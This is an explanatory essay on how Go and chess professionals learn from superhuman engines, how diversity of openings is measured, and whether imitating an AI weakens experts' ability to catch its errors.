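# How imitating AI systems affects the variety and independence of expert judgement

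## How Go and chess professionals came to learn from machines

Computer programs called engines now play Go and chess better than any human. Professionals study with them for hours a day, looking up recommended moves and using the engines' evaluations to judge their own games. There are also exact records of the moves experts play. The two games therefore offer evidence on whether people who learn a skill from a superior machine become more alike, and whether they can still tell when the machine is wrong.

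### The two games

In chess, each side starts with sixteen pieces of six kinds on a board of 64 squares. The aim is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can parry, but many professional games end in a draw. Go has fewer rules and a bigger board. Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player who fills every empty point next to an enemy stone or connected group captures and removes it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black plays first, so White gets a few points in compensation.

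The opening, the first phase of a game, is the part that professionals can prepare at home. In Go it lasts roughly 30 to 50 moves. It is also where the possibilities multiply fastest. After one move by each side, there are 400 possible sequences in chess and about 130,000 in Go (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*). After seven moves of Go there are 94 quadrillion, even when rotations and mirror images are counted as one sequence (Beheim, 2025, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*).

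Go players rely on standard patterns (*joseki* in Japanese) rather than working out every move at the board. These are established sequences of moves in one corner that leave both sides with an equal share of the gains. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes how players built up these patterns over centuries by trying them in game after game and dropping the ones that left one side worse off. Before engines, no one could put a number on a pattern's fairness, so strong players judged it from experience.

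Even now, no one can prove that a move is best, because that would require following every possible line of play to the end of the game. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu, who wrote today's most popular Go engine, says the largest board anyone has fully solved is 5 × 5, or possibly 5 × 6. People had been trying to work out perfect play on a 7 × 7 board since at least the 1990s, and KataGo still found a line that seems to gain Black an extra point. Wu regards even that result as a good guess by a very strong program. He also points out that an estimated 70% chance of winning is a sign that a position is unsolved, because with perfect play every position is a win, a loss or a draw.

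Copying makes sense in a game this opaque, because a move's popularity, or a great player's preference for it, is some evidence that the move is good. Beheim cites earlier work showing that Go players do choose moves partly because others play them. Players were copying each other before the engines arrived, and after 2016 professionals could also copy the engines.

### From Deep Blue to KataGo

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go took almost twenty years longer. Programmers could not reach professional strength by calculation alone, and Choi and colleagues report that the Go programs of those years had Elo ratings below 2,000, when the best humans were rated around 3,800. A player rated 200 Elo points below an opponent wins about a quarter of their games.

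Google's subsidiary DeepMind then built AlphaGo, which learned partly from records of human games. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world. Lee expected to win all five but lost four. In the second game AlphaGo played move 37, which commentators almost unanimously said no human would play. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that DeepMind's engineers afterwards put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000, and that the move persuaded Lee that the program was creative. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost to AlphaGo in private some months before Lee's match. He told Wired that the games changed how he saw Go, and Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that his world ranking then rose sharply.

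Almost no one else could learn from AlphaGo in that way, because DeepMind never released it. The company retired the program in May 2017, just after it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie of China, who called it "the God of Go", as Morris (2017) reported. By then professionals could study with Leela, a program whose February 2017 update had brought AlphaGo's methods to the public. Choi and colleagues treat the updated Leela as the first available engine at least as strong as the best humans. Its developer, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, wanted to find out how deep learning worked and had no particular interest in Go. Leela therefore did not come from a demand among players whose causes could also have changed how they played, so researchers can use February 2017 as a dividing line with some confidence.

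Later in 2017 DeepMind produced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days of training it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. Michelle Kim gives that score in *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (MIT Technology Review, 27 February 2026), which Griffin (2026) reproduces in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*. According to The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught*, AlphaGo Zero's rating passed 5,000 after 40 days, compared with 3,661 for Ke Jie. On the usual Elo formula, that gap would give Ke about one win in 2,200 games.

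Volunteers soon built public engines on the same principle, first Leela Zero and then KataGo, which South Korean professionals now use more than any other. Strong engines now beat every human who plays without a head start. With a two-stone head start, the current world number one, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, won an official game against KataGo in July 2026 (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*).

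Chess has no dividing line as clear as February 2017 is for Go. Its players had already analysed the game heavily with engines such as Stockfish when DeepMind's AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, taught itself chess within hours and beat those engines. Google DeepMind (2026) adds that AlphaZero still found new strategies after decades of machine analysis.

### What an engine shows a student

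KataGo is built around a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training rather than hand-written rules. Wu explains that the network takes in a board position and produces a set of plausible next moves and an estimate of each side's chance of winning. A search procedure then plays out the promising moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, and uses the results to correct the first estimates.

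The student sees a board with a blue spot on the recommended move and a winning probability for each of the main alternatives. If the recommended move shows 54% and the move the student had in mind shows 47%, the student learns that their move's winning probability is seven percentage points lower, but not why.

Engines have come with interactive displays since 2017, according to *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025), a blog post by a competitive Go player who uses them for practice and for reviewing games. A student can put a move the engine rejected on the board, see which reply punishes it, try something else and watch the percentage change. But each attempt gives only another move and another number, so the student has to guess at any principle that connects them.

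Even the best players find it hard to understand why an AI recommends a move. Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest women in the game, told Michelle Kim that she learns from KataGo less by reasoning through each move than by building up a gut feeling. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that top players can reproduce the moves but have not yet worked out the general principles behind them. Choi and colleagues (2025) suggest that the strongest professionals adopted the new patterns more than weaker ones did because, without explanations, it takes a lot of skill to make sense of a recommendation and know how to follow it up.

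The percentages are estimates, and a position that an engine would easily win may still be hard for a person to win. Shin has both won and lost games after the display showed one side with a 5% chance of winning.

### Daily training, and what players make of it

Shin studies with KataGo every morning, following the blue spots that mark its suggested moves and rearranging the stones to work out the reasons for them. Before a match this takes up most of his waking hours, and he compared it to "an ascetic practice" when speaking to Michelle Kim. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) that he usually spends more than ten hours a day with engines, and that other professionals spend several. Many of them also play practice games against KataGo in private, according to an interview that Lantz published in 2026. Shin rarely does, because he finds the rhythm of such games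 too unlike a contest between people.

The effect is clearest in the opening. For centuries, Go teachers told their pupils that invading a corner early lost more than it gained, but players have now abandoned principles of this kind. Park Jeong-sang, a South Korean commentator, says that professionals no longer play some moves that used to be common sense. Many players told Michelle Kim that the first 50 moves of a game are often exactly what an engine would suggest. After that, there are too many possible positions for anyone to memorise, so players have to work out their own moves.

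Some of the most famous players dislike the result. Ke Jie complained in 2021 that he was as tired as the fans were of seeing the same openings, and called it "painful to watch". Lee Sedol, who retired three years after his defeat, says he learned Go as an art, and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". Both men made their names with unexpected openings, so the change took away something they were unusually good at. They have more reason than most to feel the loss, but that doesn't make their accounts of it unreliable.

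Shin partly disagrees with them. In the autobiography discussed in Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4*, he argues that individual styles have become subtler rather than disappeared, since an engine often approves of several moves and players choose among them by temperament. He also warns that a player who follows only the engine's blue spots will limit his own study. Lee has become more hopeful. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he described the gap between Shin's strength and his own as that between heaven and earth, and said Go had shown how fast human ability rises when people learn from AI. His view is compatible with the complaint that openings have become dull, since players can become much better even as their openings become less interesting.

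Women in professional Go say engines have clearly helped them. Serious training used to mean studying under the top men and playing in their circles, which women found hard to enter. Nam says engines have given women a way to train without that access. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin. Two years later Kim Chae-young won the postseason playoffs of the Korean Go League as the only woman in the field. It is plausible that engines contributed to these results, but two careers do not establish a trend, and other things may also have changed for women in those years.

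The leading male players used to seem invincible to Kim Chae-young. Once she had gone through their games with an engine, she could see that they made mistakes, and she stopped being afraid of them. She no longer had to defer to their authority because she could appeal to a stronger one, the engine. But when she doubts the engine's own move, she has no stronger player to consult.

### The argument in four steps

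The worry that these accounts raise can be set out as an argument with four premises.

1. Experts imitate the strongest AI available to them. They play what it plays or recommends because it does so.
2. Imitation reduces the variety among experts.
3. The experts' errors then come to match the AI's errors.
4. A person who checks an AI's work and shares its errors will catch few of them.

If all four hold, imitation weakens human checking of AI. But each can fail on its own, so each needs separate evidence.

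Professionals can use an engine heavily and still keep a good deal of independence. Even Shin's moves match the AI's only a little over a third of the time, and he would have found some of those moves anyway.

Published findings differ on the second premise. Choi and colleagues found in 2025 that a handful of standard patterns had come to account for a much larger share of professional play. Beheim, however, studied the first moves of the game over four centuries and found that AI had caused only a modest, short-lived disturbance. Imitation can also add variety for a time if the engine supplies moves that nobody had considered.

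Similarity among players is not enough to support the third premise, because copying the engine does no harm where the engine is right. Harm arises only if players also adopt its mistakes, and they may not. Wu describes a type of position that engines misjudge but that people usually understand soon after someone explains it.

As for the fourth, a checker can go beyond her first impressions by playing the line out, taking more time over it or consulting a different engine. Her training may also have made her a better player, in which case she could miss the errors she shares with the engine and still catch more errors overall than an untrained colleague would. Sources disagree about how much players have improved. Choi and colleagues measured a clear improvement in the quality of professionals' opening moves after February 2017, whereas TuesdayBornWhale, drawing on a different study of Go,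 thinks the effect on human performance has been minimal.

The second premise also matters less than its place in the list suggests. It is irrelevant when there is only one checker, because if she has absorbed the engine's mistakes, she will miss them however varied her colleagues are. Variety matters when several people check the same work, since a second checker adds little if she has the same blind spots as the first. A profession could therefore lose much of its variety and still have competent individual checkers, but it would lose the benefit of asking more than one of them.

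## What counts as a variety of strategies and how it is measured

Whether Go players have become more alike depends partly on how researchers measure variety. Those who study game records have borrowed methods from ecologists, who face the same problem when they compare the diversity of forests, and from economists, who face it when they assess whether a few firms dominate a market.

### From a count to an effective number

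The simplest measure is richness, the number of different strategies that appear at least once. In four centuries of Go records, Beheim counted 256 different pairs of first moves, treating rotations and mirror images as the same. But eight of those pairs account for 90% of the games. Richness doesn't measure evenness, which is how close players come to using all the strategies equally often.

An effective number of strategies combines richness and evenness. It is the number of equally common strategies that would give the observed diversity. For Beheim's openings, it is 11.1.

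Jost, in *Entropy and diversity*, explains why this number is better than the indices ecologists had long used. One of them, Shannon entropy, is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a randomly drawn item using the most efficient questions. Eight equally common species have an entropy of 3 and sixteen have an entropy of 4, though almost anyone would call the second community twice as diverse. Jost therefore converts entropy into the number of equally common species that would produce it, which is 8 for the first community and 16 for the second.

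Hill published the general formula in 1973:

D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

Here p_i is the share of games in which players use strategy i, and q is a number the researcher chooses. At q = 0 every strategy that appears counts as one, so D_0 is richness. As q increases, rare strategies matter less. At q = 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, but as q approaches 1, D_q approaches exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), the exponential of Shannon entropy, which is called Shannon diversity. Jost shows that Shannon diversity weights each strategy exactly by its frequency, while lower values of q favour rare strategies and higher values favour common ones.

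At q = 2 the formula becomes 1 / Σ p_i². The denominator is the chance that two games drawn at random use the same strategy. Economists call it the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) and use it to measure concentration, the degree to which a few firms, or in this case strategies, account for most of the activity. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with market shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%, whose squares add up to 2,600. A monopoly scores 10,000 on this scale. If shares are written as fractions, a monopoly scores 1 and the four firms score 0.26, which makes them equivalent to 3.8 equal firms. Choi and colleagues use fractions in their work on Go, so an HHI of 0.05 there means 20 effective patterns.

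They also report the four-pattern concentration ratio (CR4), the combined share of the four most common patterns. It is easy to understand, but the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Hearing on Market Concentration* (2019) warns that such ratios don't show how the combined share is split among the leaders or how the remainder is split among the rest.

### A hundred games, before and after

Suppose players use ten openings ten times each in 100 games. Some years later, in another 100 games, they use a new opening 55 times, nine of the old ones five times each, and the tenth old one not at all.

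| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Richness (q = 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Shannon diversity (q = 1) | 10 | 5.3 |
| Effective number at q = 2 | 10 | 3.1 |
| HHI | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| CR4 | 40% | 70% |

The later HHI is 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325, and 1 / 0.325 is about 3.1. The later entropy, using natural logarithms, is 1.68, and e^1.68 is about 5.3.

Richness is unchanged, but by the other measures the games have become much more alike. Novelty, the appearance of moves or sequences not found in earlier records, has risen from none of the games to more than half. A researcher could truthfully report either a surge of new ideas or a sharp fall in diversity, and Choi and colleagues reported both for Go.

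CR4 doesn't measure how evenly players use the top four openings. In the example, it would still be 70% if players had used the top four 18, 18, 17 and 17 times and six others five times each, but the effective number at q = 2 would be 7.3 instead of 3.1.

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the mix of openings has changed between two periods. The infomeasure software documentation page *Jensen–Shannon Divergence (JSD)* gives it as the entropy of the two periods' averaged shares minus the mean of their separate entropies. It is 0 when the shares are identical. With base-two logarithms, it is 1 when the periods have no openings in common, and 0.38 in the example.

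The divergence measures how much the mix of openings changed between two periods, not how diverse it was. Swapping the two periods, so that diversity rises from 5.3 to 10, leaves the divergence at 0.38. If players had dropped all ten openings and taken up ten new ones in equal numbers, the divergence would be 1 and the effective number would still be 10. Beheim's conclusion that AI caused only a short-lived disturbance rests largely on this measure. When the divergence returns to its old level, openings are again changing at their old pace, which can happen whether players use many openings or few. Beheim therefore tracks Shannon diversity separately.

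### Choices that can reverse a finding

The choice of q can matter a great deal. Suppose that the 45 later games without the new opening had each used a different opening. Richness would rise from 10 to 46 and Shannon diversity from 10 to 11, while the effective number at q = 2 would fall from 10 to 3.3. This would be an improvement if the aim is for unusual ideas to survive somewhere in the profession, but not if the aim is for two randomly chosen games to differ.

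In real data, too, the choice of q can change which of two communities counts as more diverse. Leinster and Cobbold compare surveys of a Caribbean coral reef from 1996 and 2005 in *Measuring diversity*. The later survey found three fewer species, but diversity was higher by two to three effective species at any q of 1 or more. In *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014) advise researchers to report diversity for at least q = 0, 1 and 2.

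The measured variety also depends on how many moves count as the opening. Xu, Li and Zhou (2015), in *Weiqi games as a tree*, found only 22 different first moves in 57,090 professional Go games, but on average a game differed from all the others after 12.4 moves. If the opening is the first 50 moves, nearly every game therefore has a unique one. Both halves of the 100-game example would then score close to 100, and the figures would not show the convergence.

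The depth at which this happens depends on the size of the database. In *Zipf law in the popularity distribution of chess openings*, Blasius and Tönjes (2007) found that in 1.4 million chess games, a few fashionable openings account for most games up to about 15 half-moves (single turns by one player), and rare sequences account for most beyond that. They show that this shift results mathematically from repeated branching, not from any change in how people play. By their formula, the shift would come four or five half-moves earlier in a database a hundredth of the size.

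Beheim counts only the first two moves, a choice he tested by comparing the first 50 moves of 6,000 games. For each pair of games, he measured how many moves he would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The games fell into clusters that corresponded closely to their first few moves, so the first two can serve as a label for a whole family of openings. But players can change everything from the tenth move onwards without changing the label.

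Choi and colleagues instead count the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fight. They leave out later corners because the stones already on the board affect play there, and they repeat the analysis with ten moves as a check. A corner count and a whole-board count can easily give different results. If every professional used only four corner patterns, the four corners could still combine them in up to 256 ways, so the boards would look varied. Players can also keep the same first two moves while converging on the same corner sequences, so Beheim's result and that of Choi and colleagues may both be correct.

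Any count also needs a rule for when two openings are the same. Three orders of play that lead to one position are three openings if a researcher counts sequences, but only one if the researcher counts positions. Leinster and Cobbold deal with this by giving every pair of types a similarity between 0 and 1. At q = 2, their measure is one divided by the average similarity of two individuals drawn at random. They apply it to butterflies in an Ecuadorian rainforest. When they treated every species as wholly different, the canopy was at least as diverse as the undergrowth at every q. When they treated species of the same genus as half similar, the undergrowth was more diverse for q above about 1, because most of the canopy butterflies belonged to a single genus. Someone has to choose the similarities, and for openings this is a matter of judgement, because two openings may differ in most of their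 moves and still be part of the same plan.

Categories can be too broad as well as too fine. The OECD notes that industry categories in census data are typically more than a hundred times the size of a real market, and that they can show concentration rising when it has fallen in the real markets.

Sample size is a more ordinary problem, but it can distort the results as much. An opening that players choose once in 200 games has about a 40% chance of appearing in a sample of 100 games and is almost certain to appear in a sample of 2,000. A period with more surviving records will therefore look richer. Roswell (2021), in *How to address sampling issues in biodiversity measurement?*, points out that two people could survey the same sites with the same technique and find opposite trends in richness just because one sampled more. Chao and colleagues add that the bias shrinks as q rises. The bias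 is serious for Go because more than half of the games in Beheim's database date from after 2007. Beheim corrects for it by repeatedly drawing 100 games at random from each period and averaging the results. This makes the periods comparable but measures rare strategies poorly.

A pooled count cannot separate variety within one player from variety between players. Suppose ten players each play ten games. In one profession, each player always uses the same opening, which no other player uses. In another, every player uses all ten openings once. Both pooled records show ten openings used ten times each. Jost shows that, at q = 1, the two kinds of variety can be separated because the effective number for the whole group equals the effective number within a typical member multiplied by the effective number of distinct members. This gives 1 × 10 for the first profession and 10 × 1 for the second.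 The OECD describes the same problem in economics, where ten separate markets, each with its own monopolist, look unconcentrated when combined.

A second opinion is useful only if players differ from one another. In the second profession, consulting another player adds no opening that the first player did not already use. If engines gave every player the same wider repertoire, an HHI or CR4 calculated from a year's pooled games might not change.

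### Different moves from a single source

If every professional adopted the same new move, novelty would be very high, but the effective number of strategies would be 1. This is the extreme case of a strategic monoculture, in which most members of a group use the same few strategies.

If an engine approves ten openings and the professionals, who dislike repeating each other, play them equally often, the effective number of openings is 10, the same as in the 100-game example before the new opening appeared. Shin Jin-seo's account of how individual styles survive in modern Go is close to this.

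If ten schools of players had each worked out one of the ten openings for itself, with the same share of players using each opening, every measure in the table would give the same value as it does for these professionals. But if the engine overrates a kind of position that all ten openings lead to, the professionals who trusted the list all go wrong together. The schools would each have to make the mistake separately, which could still happen if they had been taught alike, but a single bad evaluation would not be enough. Variety of behaviour is therefore different from independence of source, and independence of source matters more for catching errors. Competition economists have faced a similar problem. The OECD says that the HHI needs adjusting when firms in a market have minority shareholders in common, even though the firms have separate names and sales.

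Frequency tables for a single period cannot show that players rely on a common source, but the way players respond when that source changes sometimes can. Beheim describes a case from before the engines. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, a certain eighth move was becoming popular in one Go opening, and its win rate was respectable. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, singled it out as poor, and it soon vanished from professional play. Players may have checked his verdict and agreed, but the move had not been losing games, so it looks as if many of them relied on his opinion. It would be similar evidence if a new version of an engine rejected one of the ten approved openings and everyone dropped it within a few months.

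Players can also resemble each other without copying. Beheim finds that self-taught engines did not displace the main families of openings that people established during the twentieth century. He takes this as a sign that humans and engines arrived at them independently. Such independent agreement is good evidence that the openings are sound. But if a thousand professionals play an opening because an engine recommends it, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the engine's recommendation, unless they have tested the opening themselves.

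## Copying a move, learning from it and deferring to it

When a thousand professionals play an engine's move, the weight their agreement deserves depends on why each of them plays it, which the game records would not show. Some may have memorised the move, others may have worked out why it is strong, and others may think it is a mistake but trust the engine more than their own judgement.

### Three players and one move

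Suppose Mina, Jun and Hana are Go players who each invade a corner early in the game, as an engine recommends. The invader gets territory in the corner, and the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board.

Mina has seen the engine invade in this position many times, so she invades too, without knowing what makes the move good. Jun tried out variations with the engine until he saw that the wall his opponent would get was too far from the opponent's other stones to be much use. Hana studied the position and decided that the wall was worth more than the corner. The engine gave the invasion a 54% chance of winning and her own move 47%, so she deferred to the engine and invaded, without finding out where she had gone wrong.

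The invasion could be a mistake if the opponent had one more stone on the side of the board, where it would work well with the wall.

| Situation | Mina | Jun | Hana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position, engine recommends invading | Invades | Invades | Invades |
| Extra stone, no engine available | Invades | Does not invade | Does not invade |
| Extra stone, engine wrongly recommends invading | Invades | Does not invade | Invades |

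Mina always invades because the corner looks the same. Jun's choice depends on the extra stone. Hana's own answer to the new position is right, although only because she overrates walls, and she gives it up when she can see the engine's opinion.

Mina and Hana both imitate the engine, since they play its move on trust. Only Hana defers to it, meaning that she replaces her own judgement with its evaluation, because Mina had no judgement to replace. Jun does neither, even if he would never have found the move alone.

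Deference is often sensible. If the engine is right in 95 of every 100 positions where Hana disagrees with it, she will play better by always deferring to it. But if her job is to check the engine, always deferring is a bad policy, because she lets through the errors she noticed in the other five positions.

### How professional play changed after 2016

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of what players took from engines. It covers more than 5.8 million decisions that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using up to the first 60 moves of each game. For every decision, KataGo chose a move for the same position and estimated the chance of winning after its move and after the player's. The Decision Quality Index is 100 minus the difference between the two estimates in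 percentage points. If KataGo's move has a 54% chance of winning and the player's has 47%, the player scores 93.

The quality of Go players' decisions, adjusted for differences between players, barely changed for 66 years. It rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong public engines in 2017.

Shin and colleagues measured each game's novelty by finding the move at which it first departed from every earlier game in the database and subtracting that move's number from 60. A game that became new at move 10 scores 50 on this Novelty Index, and earlier departures score higher. The index tends to fall over time because each new game adds to the sequences that later players can repeat, but it rose sharply after 2016–17.

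The researchers then asked whether the two changes were connected. Before the engines, the novel move in a game scored 0.61 points lower on quality than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the move number. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points, and novel moves improved by 0.515 points more than that. This extra gain is the basis for the paper's title.

The study offers weaker support than its title suggests. Novel moves improved more than other moves but were still about 0.09 points worse. Each game also has only one novel move, or about one in every 60 decisions. By a rough calculation from the published figures, novel moves directly contributed only about 3% of the total improvement. Novelty could have had a larger indirect effect by leading to positions that players handled better, but the researchers did not establish this and leave open whether novelty caused the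 improvement.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) also found this improvement in a separate analysis of 749,190 moves from 2015 to 2019, published in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, the journal version of their 2021 paper. They used Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves of each game. Before February 2017, professionals' moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the engine's best. That gap then shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%. Moves at least ten points worse than the engine's best became about a third less common.

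Both studies use an engine to grade people who trained with engines. If a player copies an engine's mistake and the grading engine makes the same mistake, the player gets full marks. A higher score therefore shows closer agreement with engines, and shows better play only to the extent that the engines are right.

The results of games provide a separate check, because an engine doesn't decide who wins. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, found that by the engine's grading, winners' moves lost 3.43 points on average and losers' moves 3.88, so the grades are somewhat related to winning. Choi and colleagues found that players under 27, whose moves had improved more than older players', won 58.5% of their games against older opponents in 2017–19, up from 53.1% in 2015–16. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway as teenagers matured.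 Even so, it is hard to believe that players had only learned to play moves that engines rate highly, without getting better at the game.

### Could players simply have memorised the moves?

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether memorising engine moves could explain the improvement. Each test rules out only some kinds of memorising.

One analysis left out every decision that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016, so exact copying of KataGo's top-ranked moves can't fully explain the improvement. But engines display several good moves, and a memorised second-best move would remain in the sample, as would another engine's first choice if it differed from KataGo's.

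Leaving out moves that match the engine's can also show an improvement where there is none. Suppose a player departs from the engine in nine positions, losing one point in the first, two in the second and so on up to nine. The median loss is five points. If the player memorises the engine's answers to the four worst positions, those four drop out of the sample and the median falls to three, even though the player handles the other five as before.

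Another test covered later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had departed from every earlier game in the database, yet quality still rose for moves 21 to 50. (The researchers examined moves up to 60 but report the rise only as far as 50.) Memory of whole-board positions is therefore unlikely to explain the rise. Players could still have memorised standard corner patterns from an engine, since these can appear at move 30 on a board nobody has seen before.

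The researchers also examined replies to surprises. If both players are reciting the same engine sequence and one departs from it, the other should have no memorised reply. Yet the quality of these replies rose too. Memorising only the engine's main line can't explain this improvement, but using an engine to prepare for departures could. Players have most reason to prepare for familiar human moves that the engine rejects, because those are the likeliest departures.

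Novel moves still appeared earlier in games when the researchers counted only those that differed from KataGo's choice. The same was true when they added 600,000 engine moves to the database, dated just before superhuman engines appeared, so that players who repeated those sequences would no longer count as original. At 60 moves a game, those moves amount to only 10,000 games, a small part of what professionals could have explored with engines over several years.

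Together, the tests make it very unlikely that players were only reciting sequences, but they don't show that players understood the moves as Jun does. If Mina turns what she has seen into a rule, such as "invade corners early", she can apply it on an unfamiliar board, at move 30 and after a surprise. She could therefore do better on all of these tests without knowing when the rule fails.

Another clue is that players improved mostly early in the game. Shin, Kim and Kim found clear gains in the first 50 moves and none between moves 51 and 140. Choi and colleagues found that younger players improved by 0.203 points per move more than older players across the first 30 moves, but by only 0.050 more across the first 180. An extra gain confined to the first 30 moves would average 0.034 over 180, so younger players gained little extra after move 30.

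Choi and colleagues suggest that players learn most in the opening because uncertainty is greatest there. But Shin, Kim and Kim found that players' moves fell furthest short of the engine's in the middle game, so players had the most to gain there. Shin and colleagues suggest that middle-game positions may be too complex and varied for players to learn from. If so, what players learned from engines works best in positions similar to those they have studied, and seems to be more a set of patterns and rules of thumb than a general understanding of the game.

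### What different machines taught

Players learned much more from engines they could query than from AlphaGo's published games. Shin, Kim and Kim analysed about 1.36 million moves by South Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. After AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, players could study its moves, including those from 50 self-play games that DeepMind published in May 2017, but the gap between their play and an engine's hardly changed.

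It fell markedly after October 2017, when Leela Zero came out, followed by interactive study tools. Choi and colleagues date the change from February 2017, but their figures also fit a gradual improvement. They estimate a gain of about 0.2 points in the first full quarter after that date and up to 1.3 points later.

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from an AI's "reasoning process" and not from its actions alone. These tools display percentages and sample continuations, and calling that "reasoning" overstates it. Students may have benefited more from now being able to test their own ideas. We also can't use the timing to separate the effect of the tools from that of having a superhuman engine to practise with at any hour.

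South Korean men have to serve in the military for 18 to 24 months, during which professionals can play in at most one tournament a month and have little access to powerful computers. Players who were serving when the engines appeared did not improve. After October 2017, the gap between human and engine play shrank by 0.28 points more among the other players than among those serving. Players who had served in 2015, before the engines, had not fallen behind in the same way, so service itself is an unlikely cause. But conscripts were cut off from other professionals as well as from engines, so some of the players who improved may have learned the new moves from colleagues without studying the engine's analysis.

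Weaker machines can also be useful, but mainly as practice partners. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but remained practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this difference to estimate the effect of access, following about 20,000 players through more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000. Access raised ratings by about 11 Elo points, which makes a player roughly 3% more likely to beat a former equal. This probably understates the benefit of training with a computer, because the researchers knew who lived where computers were on sale but not who used them.

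Only players weaker than the best available machine benefited, and they gained more where there were few tournaments for practising against people. Similarly, Choi and colleagues found no improvement among Go professionals after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far below their level.

Players with access to chess computers were also less successful at exploiting their opponents' blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka argue that machines don't get tired or lose concentration, so people who train with them get less practice at exploiting such lapses. Early chess computers played plenty of bad moves, but perhaps not the kinds that people make. Players can therefore become stronger overall while getting worse at noticing errors that computers rarely make. The blunders in the study were human, so we can't infer from this finding how well the same players would notice a machine's errors.

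### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

A more direct way to find out whether people have learned an idea is to teach it to them and then test them on a different position. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this with four leading chess grandmasters in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. The researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of internal activity associated with its plans. They kept the patterns that improved another AI's play and contained information missing from human games, then found positions that illustrated each one.

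The grandmasters first chose moves in a set of these positions. They then saw AlphaZero's choices and calculations for the same positions, and finally chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each test had only 12 or 16 positions, and the fourth grandmaster's gain was one extra correct answer. No comparison group took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, so practice or an easier second test could explain part of the gain.

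The grandmasters' comments are more informative than their scores. In one position, AlphaZero's line attacked with a bishop and retreated it as soon as Black pushed a pawn to drive it away. A grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the retreat square. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster explained that the pawn's advance made Black's planned counterattack less effective and gave White a target. The advance also made possible a later winning queen sacrifice, which would lose if the pawn were still on its original square. Someone who had memorised the sacrifice without noticing the pawn would lose by playing it in a nearly identical position. The grandmaster's score on this idea rose from zero to two out of four.

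In another case, a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move before any teaching but missed the quiet queen move and slow pawn advance in its continuation. In a later position illustrating the same idea, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move for fear of a rook move that, by AlphaZero's evaluation, misplaced the rook. The grandmaster and AlphaZero had first agreed on a move even though they evaluated such positions differently.

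Grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final test but chose another. Schut and colleagues attribute this to overthinking and a preference for familiar strategies. These answers counted as wrong, although the players had seen AlphaZero's idea and judged differently. Any player who was right where AlphaZero was mistaken would also have been marked wrong.

### What a match rate can show

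A match rate is the share of a player's moves that are the same as an engine's choice. It is the most widely quoted sign that players copy engines, but it is easy to misread.

In Shin and colleagues' database, which begins in 1950, 40% of moves matched KataGo's choice. For most of that period there was no superhuman engine to copy, so in many of these matches a strong player and a strong program must have found the same good move independently.

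A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (*baduk* is the Korean name for Go) found that Shin Jin-seo's match rate was 37.5%, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals. His figure is not directly comparable with the 40% average for professionals since 1950, because the two studies define a match differently and cover different games. The 40% comes only from the first 60 moves, and a count that included the middle game would probably be lower. Shin Jin-seo's nine-point lead over other professionals is more meaningful because both numbers come from the same study. But the lead does not by itself show that he copies engines, since the strongest player in the world should find more of the best moves with or without copying.

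Choi and colleagues use another definition. They count how many of a player's first 15 moves are the engine's first choice, or among its top three or top five. Suppose a player makes the engine's first choice six times, its second or third choice five times, and some other move four times. The match rate is 40% if only the first choice counts and 73% if any of the top three counts.

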